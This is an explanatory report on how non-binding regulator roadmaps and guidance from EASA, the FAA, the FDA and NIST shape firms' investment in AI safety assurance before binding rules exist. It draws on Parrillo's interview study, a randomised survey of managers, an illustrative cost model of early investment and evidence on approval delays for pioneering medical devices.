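# How non-binding regulator roadmaps shape industry safety investment before rules exist

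## What counts as a non-binding regulator roadmap?

A non-binding regulator roadmap is a public document that describes how a regulator expects to handle a new technology for which it has not yet written rules. Most roadmaps cover the safety problems the regulator foresees, the principles it intends to apply, the research it wants and a rough timetable. Firms have no legal duty to follow them. The aviation regulators of the European Union and the United States have both published roadmaps for artificial intelligence since 2020, and the US regulator of medical devices has published a similar action plan.

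Aircraft and medical devices take years to develop, so a firm often has to choose a design, and a way to show that it is safe, long before binding rules arrive. Machine learning makes it hard to choose a way to show safety. Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe by tracing the code back to written requirements, but they cannot do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and is stored in thousands of numerical weights. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledged in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI.

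A firm that reads a non-binding roadmap may pay for research into new methods, commit early to a method the regulator has named, or carry on as before. Its choice depends partly on how much the regulator has asked for and what happens if the firm declines.

### From roadmap to binding rule

Roadmaps are a form of soft law, which here means a public body's published expectations that create no legal duty by themselves. Legal scholars often use the term more broadly. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, includes any instrument that sets substantive expectations the government cannot directly enforce, including private standards, professional codes and companies' own principles. Using a similarly broad definition, researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 AI programmes published between 2001 and 2019, around 90% of them in the last three years, Tech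 Monitor reported. Marchant attributes the popularity of soft law to the fact that public bodies can adopt and revise it quickly, without formal rulemaking. However, the wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance.

The forms that public bodies use run roughly from least to most specific. The first is the **roadmap**, which shows firms where the regulator is heading and which problems it considers unsolved. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) called its first AI roadmap an initial proposal and a basis for discussion, and promised to amend it once a year (EASA, 2020), though the second version came three years later. A firm that ignores a roadmap breaks no rule, but it loses some early warning and perhaps a chance to influence what comes next.

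A **concept paper** is detailed provisional guidance that a regulator publishes for use and comment before rulemaking. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning is 283 pages long. It contains objectives that applicants should expect to meet and, where EASA could already suggest them, ways of meeting them. EASA said it wanted to tell applicants early what it expects, and warned that following the paper does not guarantee approval. Firms can lawfully ignore the paper, but EASA can bring the same material into an individual certification project, so a firm that applies for approval now may have to deal with it anyway.

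A **voluntary framework** describes a general process for managing risk, usually for many industries at once. The main example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A firm can use the parts it finds useful and ignore the rest without direct consequences. The order of the scale is approximate here, since EASA's concept paper is much more detailed than NIST's framework.

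**Guidance** is an agency's statement of how it expects to apply existing law. The agency usually issues a draft for comment and then a final version. A firm may propose another way to comply, but it must persuade the agency's reviewers that the alternative is good enough. Interviews in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* show that how free firms feel to do this varies greatly between fields. The FAA's roadmap includes a timetable for issuing guidance. The agency planned to release a draft policy statement in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early, and to publish papers in early 2026 setting out stable policy on particular uses. More general guidance, in the form of advisory circulars, was to follow, but the agency gave no date for it.

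An **accepted consensus standard** is more specific still. A committee of industry, regulators and researchers writes a technical standard, and a regulator then accepts it as a means of compliance, a method of showing that a product meets a rule. Even an accepted standard is not binding in Europe. EASA's *FAQ n.19205* (2015) says that firms need not follow a published means of compliance, because it is only one way to comply. But EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* describes a "presumption of compliance", under which national authorities must treat a firm that follows the published method as complying with the law. A firm that uses another method must show that it complies. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)* records one example from November 2026, when EASA updated its accepted methods for drone operations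 with an industry specification for data on restricted zones. The equivalent for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, was still a draft when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, presented it at an FAA meeting in August 2025.

The **binding rule** is at the end of the scale. In EU aviation, the European Commission adopts the implementing rules, which EASA describes as binding in their entirety. A firm that does not comply cannot lawfully put its product into service.

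AI products are regulated even before such a rule appears. US aviation regulations require the designer of any aircraft system to show that it performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptably controlled. The FAA expects these requirements to be adequate for models whose training ends before they enter service. So an aircraft maker that ignores every roadmap and concept paper must still prove that its system is safe, but it has no agreed way of doing so.

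### The issuing bodies and their documents

The most relevant documents come from four public bodies. EASA certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the European Union, and the FAA does the same in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats patients. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards.

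EASA, the FAA and the FDA can each withhold approval from a product that needs it, which gives their informal documents more weight than the text alone would. NIST has no such power because it is not a regulator, and it does not approve products or issue fines.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA AI Roadmap 1.0 | February 2020 | Replaced by version 2.0 |
| FDA action plan for AI-based medical software | January 2021 | Non-binding statement of planned steps |
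| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Voluntary |
| EASA AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Current version in August 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Provisional guidance |
| FAA roadmap, version I | July 2024 | Non-binding "living document" |
| EASA's first proposed AI specifications | November 2025 | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |

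EASA has gone furthest along the scale. EASA (2026) describes its proposed specifications as a response to the EU's AI Act, and they are the first step from provisional guidance towards formal requirements. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) announced when it opened the consultation that the latest draft concept paper is the last one planned under the current roadmap. More than six years have passed since the first roadmap, and firms have had to make design decisions throughout.

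### What safety investment is, and why it is hard to see

Safety investment means the money, staff and time a firm puts into assurance research, testing, documentation or safer design. Assurance means the activities and evidence that justify a claim that a system is acceptably safe.

Outsiders can see very little of what companies spend on safety, because companies usually publish one figure for research and development and rarely say how much of it went to safety. Many could not separate out the safety share precisely. An engineer who tests a landing camera in fog, for example, is improving the product and collecting safety evidence at the same time, and the company could reasonably record the work under either budget. Anyone who wants to know whether a roadmap raised safety investment therefore has to rely on indirect measures.

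Joint research projects are the easiest to find because they have names, dates and published reports. They are a poor guide to what firms spend, since public money often pays for them. MLEAP, a project on how to approve machine learning in aviation, contributed to EASA's concept paper and was part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. A company that takes part in such a project has certainly committed some staff time, but it may not have spent anything more.

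Work on standards also takes engineers' time, sometimes for years. But firms join committees for different reasons, which attendance lists don't record. Some want a sound method, and others want the eventual standard to suit a product they have already designed.

Documentation is better evidence, because a firm usually has to do the work before it can write it up. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes what the avionics maker Collins Aerospace gave the FAA for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The file covered the network's design, the origin of its training data, the training procedure and the test results. But most certification files are confidential, and the ones that firms choose to describe in public are unlikely to be typical.

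Stated plans and principles are the weakest substitute. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* shows what US manufacturers want regulators to think about AI, but a trade association can publish such a text without any member changing its budget. Marchant warns that organisations sometimes use soft law as "whitewashing", to make it look as if someone is dealing with a problem.

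### Signs of steering, lock-in and neglect

A roadmap steers a firm if it leads the firm to do safety work that it would otherwise have done later or not at all. Signs of this are new assurance projects and new specialist staff after publication, particularly on problems that the regulator had named and the firm had not been working on. The evidence is stronger if firms that had no part in producing the roadmap start such work.

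Lock-in, the continued use of an early method because switching has become expensive or slow, even if another method might be better, takes longer to show. It can develop when a firm trains its staff in the method the regulator first described and buys tools to match, a committee copies the method into a standard, and later applicants use it because reviewers know it. Agreement on a single method does not establish lock-in, because that method may be the best one available. Stronger evidence would be a firm that dropped a better alternative because of the expense or delay of getting it accepted.

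A firm that neglects a roadmap leaves its budgets, staffing and designs unchanged. Neglect can be hard to recognise because a firm may cite the roadmap in presentations and rename its existing tests in the regulator's terms while changing nothing else. A firm that has read the roadmap and decided to wait for the final rule will also look much like one that never read it.

A single document can produce more than one of these results. Firms might begin useful research because of a concept paper and find ten years later that they cannot afford to switch from the method it led them to.

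### Who is following whom?

A clear rise in safety work after a roadmap does not show that the roadmap caused it, because regulators often write down what industry is already doing. For example, an advisory committee recommended the FAA's AI roadmap in 2022, partly to reduce uncertainty in the industry. The agency then held technical meetings with companies in 2023 and 2024 and drew on them for its principles. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, told the same committee that the spread of AI applications in aviation had created the urgent need for action. When the roadmap came out, The Air Current found "no real surprises" in it and saw the FAA as joining an emerging industry consensus. Firms that later follow the roadmap's recommendations may only be continuing with their own plans.

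Influence ran from firms to the regulator in Europe as well. EASA worked through practical examples for its concept paper in joint projects with Boeing and with Daedalean, a company developing a camera-based landing system. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explains that the agency widened its roadmap to cover AI that reasons from explicit rules and stored knowledge because existing safety standards had pushed some applicants away from machine learning and back towards those techniques. Someone who saw only the new roadmap and the new products might easily conclude that the roadmap had prompted the change.

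Publication dates are a limited guide to whether a roadmap influenced a project. The final report of a US research project, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), appeared almost two years after the FAA's roadmap and addresses exactly the questions the roadmap raises, but the work began in September 2021, almost three years before the roadmap. Relying on dates can also mean missing a roadmap's influence, because companies that attended the FAA's meetings had a fair idea of what was coming and may have adjusted their plans before the roadmap was published.

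Measuring a roadmap's effect requires an estimate of what firms would have done without it. Suppose an avionics maker has 10 engineers working on assurance for machine learning when a roadmap appears, and 16 two years later. If a similar company that the roadmap did not affect went from 10 to 15 over the same period, the roadmap can account for about one of the six extra engineers. The other five reflect industry-wide changes.

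In aviation it is very hard to find a company that was not exposed to a roadmap. EASA published its first roadmap four years before the FAA did, but American firms are not a clean comparison group for those years. Large manufacturers sell on both sides of the Atlantic and need approval from both agencies, so an American supplier could well have been reading EASA's papers since 2020. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, compare the two regimes because the differences cause trouble for companies like theirs.

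Some evidence can still separate a roadmap's influence from coincidence. A firm might adopt a requirement found only in the roadmap and not already used in the industry. Its engineers might say they changed a design because of the roadmap, and have dated records to support them. Spending might rise in firms that need the regulator's approval but stay flat in comparable firms that do not. A count of projects that mention the roadmap is much weaker evidence, since any project seeking funds or approval has a reason to mention it.

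## Why would a firm act on a document it may legally ignore?

A firm that ignores non-binding guidance may wait longer for an approval, attract more inspections or have to defend itself in an enforcement case. Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo investigated how far such risks make firms comply in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*. He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017 about eight areas of US federal regulation, including medical products, aviation, banking and the environment. About a quarter were agency officials, almost half worked in or for industry, and most of the others came from campaign groups and trade unions.

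Parrillo concluded that firms often feel overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, though in some fields the pressure is almost absent. He found little sign that officials were using guidance to impose rules by stealth, as critics had long alleged. The pressure came mostly from how Congress had designed each regulatory system. Its four main sources were the need for an agency's approval, continuous monitoring, compliance staff inside firms, and the threat of enforcement.

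He found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, and then asking those people for others. Such a sample helps explain how guidance works, but it is a poor measure of how often firms follow it. Of the 100 interviewees outside government, 58 had once worked for an agency, and they may consider an agency's wishes more important than most managers do. Few of the 135 interviewees knew aviation well, since at most 11%, or about 15 people, were FAA specialists.

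### Pre-approval

A firm that needs an agency's approval to sell a product has a strong reason to find out what the agency wants. According to Parrillo, the pressure grows if the approval is vital to the business, if the legal criteria leave the outcome uncertain, if a failed application is expensive to repeat, and if the agency can delay its decision.

Makers of drugs and medical devices may invest tens or hundreds of millions of dollars before the FDA decides whether their evidence is good enough. A former senior FDA official said the rules for getting a product approved were "first, find out what FDA wants", and "second, do it and don't argue". A company can ask in advance whether it may design a study differently from the FDA's non-binding guidance. Another former official said the agency often answers that it may, but that the design "will be a review issue". The company then does not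 find out whether the FDA accepts the study until it has paid for it.

Firms respond even to provisional texts. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval follow the FDA's draft guidance almost without exception, because it shows the agency's latest thinking. This finding is the most relevant to roadmaps and concept papers, but FDA drafts often describe the studies the agency wants to see, and few roadmaps are that specific.

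A regulator's power to delay approval matters as much as its power to refuse it. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and a delay of a year or two can let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill must renew its emissions permit every five years, but its old permit stays valid while the EPA considers the renewal. A former senior EPA official said mills can therefore push back in a way that carmakers would not dare to.

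The pressure can also disappear once a firm has its approval. Pesticide makers run the studies the EPA recommends because they cannot sell a new product without registering it. After that, the EPA can withdraw the registration only through a lengthy proceeding, and an EPA official said manufacturers are then in a strong position to refuse further requests.

### Continuous monitoring

Banks follow guidance largely because they want their examiners to trust them. Several agencies may supervise the same bank, and each usually sends a team of examiners every one to three years. The law is so complicated that every bank breaks some part of it, so banks need examiners to believe their mistakes are honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". In one case, an examiner criticised a bank based on an article he had written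 for a Federal Reserve magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank chose not to argue.

A bank will give up only so much for a regulator's goodwill. One interviewee, who had worked in consumer finance, thought a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify antagonising a regulator, but one worth $100 million might.

People who deal with the FDA disagreed about whether goodwill affects its decisions. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who advises companies on the agency's rules, said that firms had come to behave "as if FDA approves drugs because they like you", when approval depends on the data. Even if mistaken, that belief can make a firm comply. At the EPA, the belief seems to have some basis. Parrillo cites a statistical study of permits in six states, which found that companies with better compliance records received permits sooner,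 after allowing for other factors.

### Compliance staff

Firms often leave guidance to staff who are unlikely to challenge it. Companies that the FDA regulates have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mainly by scientists and engineers, to deal with the agency. Klasmeier said these departments regard disagreement with the FDA as a failure and treat its guidance as law, even when the company's lawyers tell them it is not. Since they usually decide how to approach the agency, many objections the company could raise never reach it.

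Richard Naples, a chemist by training and chief regulatory officer of the device maker Becton Dickinson, described a division of labour similar to the one Klasmeier described. His account supports Klasmeier's because Klasmeier is a lawyer and might be expected to find other departments too timid. Naples generally followed guidance, including drafts, but sometimes asked for an exception on a particular point and gave scientific reasons. He had brought lawyers to only a handful of FDA meetings in 25 years.

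Compliance departments have spread well beyond medicine since 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines began encouraging companies to create them. Other operational staff can also lead a firm to follow guidance. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company said that product safety and quality staff handled most guidance there, and she could not remember any of them asking whether the company could ignore it. If that is typical, guidance may change a design without anyone in the firm weighing the costs and benefits. Parrillo is cautious about this, however, because the authority of compliance officers varies between firms and companies publish little about it.

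### The threat of enforcement

Even a firm that needs no approval and rarely meets its regulator may follow guidance to avoid being accused of breaking the underlying law. Parrillo breaks this risk into four parts, which can be combined to give the expected cost of departing from guidance, p × (C + q × S). Here p is the chance that the agency notices and starts a case, C is the cost of the case whatever its outcome, q is the chance that the firm loses, and S is the cost of the penalty.

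In US healthcare, the penalty can be so large that firms are afraid to test their legal arguments in court. The government can exclude a hospital or supplier from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. At the time of the study, it was excluding 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year from federal health programmes. Several hospitals closed soon after losing access. Providers therefore tend to settle, and courts seldom decide whether officials read the law correctly.

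Fines have less effect on large companies because they are often small compared with revenue from the product concerned, and the managers responsible do not pay them. Bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine, depending on who was harmed. Studies of share prices show that when a company has harmed its own customers or investors, its value usually falls by more than the penalties it can expect. In accounting fraud cases, the fall was about seven times the penalties. The studies found no such extra loss in pollution cases, where most of the victims are outsiders. A maker of unsafe medical devices or aircraft equipment therefore presumably has more to fear from bad publicity than a polluter does.

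### Where firms feel little pressure

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that it can visit the average employer about once a century. Its fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. An employer with a 1% chance of inspection each year, and certain to be fined $5,000 if inspected, would expect to lose $50 a year, plus the cost of fixing the hazard. A former OSHA official with 29 years' experience said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed the agency's guidance "not at all".

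Large companies take more notice of OSHA, although their safety departments sometimes know more than the agency does and find its guidance inadequate. Such a company may have an excellent safety record that has little to do with the guidance. Interviewees disagreed about the overall level of compliance, and several said nobody knew what it was.

Consumer protection guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is weak for a different reason. David Vladeck, a former head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, explained that without a formal rule the FTC has to prove each violation separately. It usually wins only against firms that have fallen below a standard their industry already accepts. Guidance can help preserve such a standard, as it did in 2009 for product endorsements on social media, but it rarely raises one.

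Parrillo also found weak pressure on most nonbank lenders and debt collectors. Their federal supervisor was responsible for more than 15,000 such firms, compared with about 150 large banks, and one former official said that many "hope the agency will never find them".

His most useful comparison concerns the Clean Water Act, where the same guidance applies in two different situations. The guidance explains which land counts as protected water. Landowners who ask the government for a ruling before they build must deal with officials who apply the guidance, so for them it works almost like a binding rule. It has much less influence on owners who build without asking, since the government must find them and then prove each case. The text is identical, so the difference must come from the owners' circumstances. However, owners who don't ask may be less law-abiding to begin with, which could explain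 part of the difference.

### Why agencies seldom grant exceptions

Firms would feel less pressure if they could easily persuade an agency to accept another method. Agencies are supposed to consider such requests, but officials have good reasons to refuse them. Competitors that have paid to follow the guidance complain if a rival escapes the expense. Members of Congress and campaign groups may suspect favouritism. Once an agency makes one exception, other firms ask for the same treatment.

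Parrillo recommends that agencies explain each exception in writing and then apply it to all similar cases, a practice he calls "principled flexibility". Agencies often lack the time for this, because officials have to check the firm's evidence and a busy superior usually has to agree. Firms are also reluctant to appeal to the superior of a reviewer they will meet again. One former senior FDA official urged companies to report unfair treatment but received only a couple of complaints a year.

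In aviation, the firm bears most of the expense of proving an alternative. An airline association official said that a firm that departs from an FAA advisory circular would in effect have to repeat the FAA's research and testing for its own method. FAA officials called following the guidance "the easy way".

For new technology, the FAA negotiates terms with the individual firm in a confidential "issue paper". Once the technology is mature enough, the agency publishes a policy statement that the whole industry can use. The confidentiality protects the firm's trade secrets, but competitors may still benefit from an argument that the first firm paid to develop and get accepted. A manufacturer considering its own way to assure a neural network would have to take that into account.

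### Predictions for three kinds of firm

Parrillo studied guidance that agencies were already using to apply existing law. A roadmap gives a firm much less to comply with, and an agency would struggle to treat a departure from a research agenda as evidence of a violation. Firms should therefore have little fear of enforcement. They should care more about getting approval and keeping a good relationship with the agency, since a roadmap helps them guess what reviewers will ask for later.

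A similar case appears among his examples. The FDA used guidance to persuade antibiotic makers to stop promoting their drugs for speeding up farm animals' growth. The guidance did not concern a new approval, but an official at a public interest group thought the companies complied partly because they expected a law or rule to follow and partly because they would need the FDA's cooperation on other products. Whether a firm benefits from acting this early depends on how much it would lose if it guessed wrong about future rules.

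An avionics maker has to seek certification from the same few authorities for decades, so it is likely to read every roadmap closely and try to influence the next version. It will probably not spend heavily until a document such as EASA's concept paper sets out objectives that engineers can work towards. After that, few applicants are likely to propose a rival method, because they would have to pay to prove it. Spending is also likely to rise most on products close to certification. If a firm increased its assurance work just as much on software that needs no certificate, regulatory pressure would be a poor explanation for the increase.

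A medical device maker is likely to respond faster and more literally, because it applies to the FDA repeatedly and its regulatory affairs staff are used to following drafts. A general action plan should have little effect on its own, but applications should start to reflect draft guidance before the FDA makes it final. The response should be weaker for anything the FDA wants after a device is on sale, such as voluntary monitoring. Officials at Public Citizen, a consumer group that watches the FDA closely, told Parrillo that compliance becomes a serious problem at that stage.

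**A developer of general-purpose AI**, by contrast, needs no US federal approval to release a model, and NIST cannot penalise it for ignoring the voluntary framework. It is more like a large employer under OSHA. It may employ safety researchers who know more about its systems than any official does, and it may do much safety work for its own reasons. The framework is likely to affect mostly cheaper and more visible work, such as documentation and written policies. Expensive changes to testing or design are likely only if customers, courts or legislators demand them, as some states have begun to do by citing voluntary frameworks in their laws. Vladeck's experience at the FTC also suggests that a voluntary framework would more readily bring weaker firms up to common practice than push the leaders beyond it.

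### An experiment with managers

Interviews cannot show what managers would have done if they had never heard about a regulator's plans. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* with a randomised survey of more than a thousand US managers in healthcare, retail and transport. According to an earlier working paper by the same four researchers, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), they collected 2,610 responses in August 2019 and kept 1,245, after removing people who were not managers, worked for firms with fewer than 50 employees, or had not paid attention.

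Every manager read a short paragraph about the spread of AI in business. The control group then read about the need to consider strategy, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation. The other managers read one of these instead:

- a description of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed law that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have;
- an account of what their own industry's regulator was planning, which meant the FDA for healthcare, the FTC for retail and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for transport;
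- a reminder that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already apply to AI;
- a description of California's new consumer privacy law.

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, how important they considered various ethical issues, and how they would divide an AI budget among six kinds of spending. The table shows how each group in the working paper differed from the control group.

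| Information given | Importance of safety | Planned use of AI | Budget share for AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed general law | Higher | About 16% lower | Up 3 percentage points |
| Industry regulator's plans | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law | Higher | Lower, by more than for the general law | Up 2.7 points |
| Privacy law | Higher | Lower, significant only after full adjustment for differences between managers and firms | No effect |

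Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports that all four kinds of information reduced managers' intention to adopt AI. The working paper's results all point in that direction, but its figures for the industry regulators are too uncertain to rule out chance. Small firms, with revenue below $10 million, accounted for most of the decline in planned adoption.

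The extra money for strategy came mainly out of spending on training existing employees and buying AI software. On average, managers across the control and treatment groups gave about 15% of the budget to strategy, so a rise of two or three percentage points is noticeable. The result for the general law was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the result for existing law was significant only at the looser 10% level.

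The experiment provides little evidence that news of regulation leads to more research. None of the four texts significantly changed managers' plans to cooperate on research with universities or other firms, to file patents, or to introduce new AI products. There were exceptions within industries, such as healthcare, where managers who read about the FDA's plans were more likely to expect to file patents. The total AI budget did not change significantly either. When the researchers dropped answers below $10,000, because some people might have been answering in thousands, managers who had read about their own regulator planned budgets about 38% larger than the control group's. This difference was borderline significant, and excluding people based on the budgets they reported can bias a comparison of those budgets.

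Isolated results like these are less convincing because the researchers made 88 comparisons, testing four groups against a control group on 22 main outcomes, and about four would pass a 5% test by chance alone. The safety finding is stronger because it appeared in all four groups. But all four were compared with the same control group, so the whole pattern could have arisen because that group happened to care unusually little about safety.

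The experiment's text about industry regulators most resembles a roadmap, but it gave managers in different industries very different messages. Healthcare managers read that the FDA aimed to review AI products before they went on sale. Transport managers read that NHTSA preferred voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The transport managers gave a larger share of the budget to strategy and did not significantly change their plans to use AI. This fits the idea that voluntary guidance makes firms plan without discouraging them from adopting AI. But the sample included only about 230 transport managers, or roughly 46 in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on adoption. Most of the other texts gave 2020 as the start date for new requirements, so those managers were reacting to rules that seemed only months away. The rules a roadmap anticipates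 are usually much further off.

The managers' answers also had no consequences for them. They were dividing an imaginary budget a few minutes after reading about regulation, and most worked for firms that would use AI but would not have to certify it. Spending on "AI strategy" is not necessarily safety investment, either. The survey defined it as strategy compatible with the company's overall business strategy. Cuéllar and colleagues later described it as including ethical issues, but a manager could just as well have been thinking of legal advice or which products to launch. If the money was taken from training employees to use AI properly, it might even reduce safety.

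### Evidence from actual conduct

Parrillo discusses two older voluntary programmes at the EPA. In one, the agency invited companies in 1991 to reduce their emissions of certain toxic chemicals, offering only an implicit promise of less scrutiny in return. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found that the companies that took part improved their environmental performance and later faced less enforcement.

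From 1995 the EPA also promised lower penalties to companies that audited themselves and reported their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied the years 1993 to 2003 and found that companies that reported violations of air pollution law received fewer inspections afterwards. Companies that set up audit systems had better environmental performance than similar companies that did not.

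Both studies allowed for other differences between firms, but firms chose whether to join, and well-managed ones may have been keener to. The EPA could also reward participants by reducing inspections and penalties. An aviation or medical regulator can offer something similar if early work makes a later approval quicker, but NIST cannot.

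## When does it pay a firm to wait for the rule?

A firm that starts assurance work before a rule exists may find that the work does not count toward compliance. A firm that waits avoids this risk, but it may later have to redesign a finished product or postpone a launch while it collects the missing evidence. The cheaper choice depends on how likely the rule is, how well the early work will match it, and how much it costs to catch up.

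### A model of early investment

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An avionics maker can do assurance work now at a cost of c. A binding rule arrives with probability p. If it does, the early work fits the rule with probability m, and if the work does not fit, the firm pays R to catch up. A firm that waits spends nothing now but pays R if the rule arrives. R is larger than c because the firm would have to change a settled design, perhaps while the product was earning nothing.

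Waiting has an expected cost of p × R. Starting early has an expected cost of c + p × (1 − m) × R, since the firm may pay for the early work and still have to catch up. Early work is therefore cheaper when

c < p × m × R

Suppose c is 10, R is 25 and p is 0.7. Waiting then costs 17.5 in expectation. If m is 0.8, starting early costs 13.5 and the firm should go ahead. If m is 0.5, starting early costs 18.75 and the firm should wait. The two choices cost the same when m is about 0.57.

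| Case | Expected cost of starting early | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule likely (p = 0.7), good fit (m = 0.8) | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| Rule likely (p = 0.7), uncertain fit (m = 0.5) | 18.75 | 17.5 |
| Rule less likely (p = 0.4), good fit (m = 0.8) | 12 | 10 |
| As in the first case, but the rule is six years away | 12.2 | 11 |

The last row discounts future costs at 8% a year. At that rate, even a firm with a good idea of what the rule will contain should wait if the rule is more than about four years away. EASA published its first AI roadmap more than six years ago, so a firm that did nothing in 2020 may have made a sensible choice.

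A roadmap with a timetable mainly raises p, because it makes a rule look more likely. But if m stays at 0.5, early work pays only when p is above 0.8. A concept paper that names an acceptable method raises m, which can make early work pay even if p stays the same.

Naming a method also concentrates spending on it. Suppose the rule will accept exactly one of two methods, A and B. At first each has an even chance, and the firm waits. The regulator then publishes a concept paper that describes A, which raises A's chance to 0.8 and lowers B's to 0.2. The firm now starts work on A, at an expected cost of 13.5, compared with 24 for B. Even if the work on B were free, a firm that could pursue only one method would choose A, because the risk of having to catch up would still give B an expected cost of 14.

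None of this depends on which method is better at finding dangerous faults. As more firms invest in A, the regulator also has more reason to accept it, which raises m again and could start lock-in.

A firm can also try to raise m by helping to write the standard. In the example, raising m from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the firm's lowest available cost from 17.5 to 13.5, so it would be worth spending up to 4 on committee work. Even a firm with no assurance project yet therefore has a reason to join a standards committee.

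### Private benefits and the value of waiting

Safety work can pay for itself without any rule, for example by finding a fault before customers do. If b is the value of such benefits to the firm, early work pays when c < b + p × m × R. In the case with uncertain fit, b only has to exceed 1.25 for early work to pay.

A firm with a larger b would have started spending on safety before the concept paper came out, so that spending cannot be attributed to the paper. The companies with the most to lose from an accident may therefore spend the most on safety but respond least to a new document.

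The size of b depends partly on the courts. Rogers notes in *Regulating the Innovators* that FDA clearance gives device makers some legal protection, which they lose when the agency deregulates their product. Lawsuits can then cost a firm up to 3.8% of its annual revenue, and the risk of them can affect how much it invests in safety. Less regulation could therefore raise the private benefit of safety work while lowering the regulatory benefit.

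The simple model also leaves out what a firm can learn by waiting. Economists who study investment under uncertainty treat the chance to postpone an irreversible expense as an option that has value. Kwon, Youtie and colleagues (2022), in *How does regulatory uncertainty shape the innovation process?*, explain that this theory predicts firms facing regulatory uncertainty will "wait and see" when they could not recover their investment. They also describe earlier studies as somewhat mixed on this. The cost of most assurance work is hard to recover, since a firm can't sell test results for its own landing camera to anyone else.

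Suppose that the regulator will publish a new draft in a year that settles which method the rule accepts, and that waiting for it raises the cost of the work from 10 to 12. With m at 0.8, a firm that starts now has an expected cost of 13.5. A firm that waits for the draft can choose the right method and pay 12, so the firm should wait for the draft, even though waiting for the rule itself would be a mistake. If the draft also settled whether there would be a rule, the expected cost of waiting for it would fall to 8.4, because the firm would do the work only if it had to.

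When a regulator promises a clearer document soon, firms may wait for it and delay the spending the regulator wants to encourage. EASA has announced that its latest draft concept paper is the last one planned under the current roadmap, which gives firms one less reason to wait.

Some work is worth doing early anyway. Almost any rule on machine learning would require a firm to know where its training data came from, so m is close to 1 for keeping records of data sources. A firm can also run a small trial of a new verification method to learn whether a larger investment makes sense. A firm that follows this reasoning would start with cheap, flexible work and put off buying specialised tools until the regulator had chosen a method.

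### What it costs to go first

Medical devices provide unusually good data on what happens to firms that go first. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) studied 847 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from applications submitted between 1977 and 2007. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, need premarket approval, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. The devices fell into 249 product codes, which the FDA uses to label narrow types of device, such as drug-eluting stents (small drug-coated tubes that hold an artery open).

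Stern ordered the devices in each product code by application date and compared how long approval took. She controlled for the firm, the medical specialty, the year, the firm's earlier approvals and whether the device qualified for faster review. She mainly compared the pioneer in each code with the first company to apply after the FDA had approved the pioneer.

The first medical device in each product code took 34% longer to get approved than later ones, or about 7.2 months longer. Stern found no significant relationship between order of entry and approval time among the later devices, so the delay fell almost entirely on the pioneers. For drugs, each later place in the order added about 2% to the approval time. Drug makers nearly always run the same three phases of clinical trials, whereas device trials take many forms, and a reviewer may have no earlier case to use as a guide.

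Stern estimated the cost of the delay in three ways:

- Pioneers had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart and circulatory devices. A delay of 7.2 months is equal to between 16% and 21% of that time.
- Bringing a high-risk device to market cost about $94 million on average, according to an industry survey. With a discount rate of 11.5%, tying up that much money for 7.2 months costs at least $6.7 million, or about 7% of the total.
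- The delay might cost a device about 8% of its lifetime revenue.

The revenue figure is the least reliable. It comes from Medtronic, a large device maker that earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products introduced in the previous three years. This share reflects the age of one company's product range, and a single device might earn revenue on a very different schedule.

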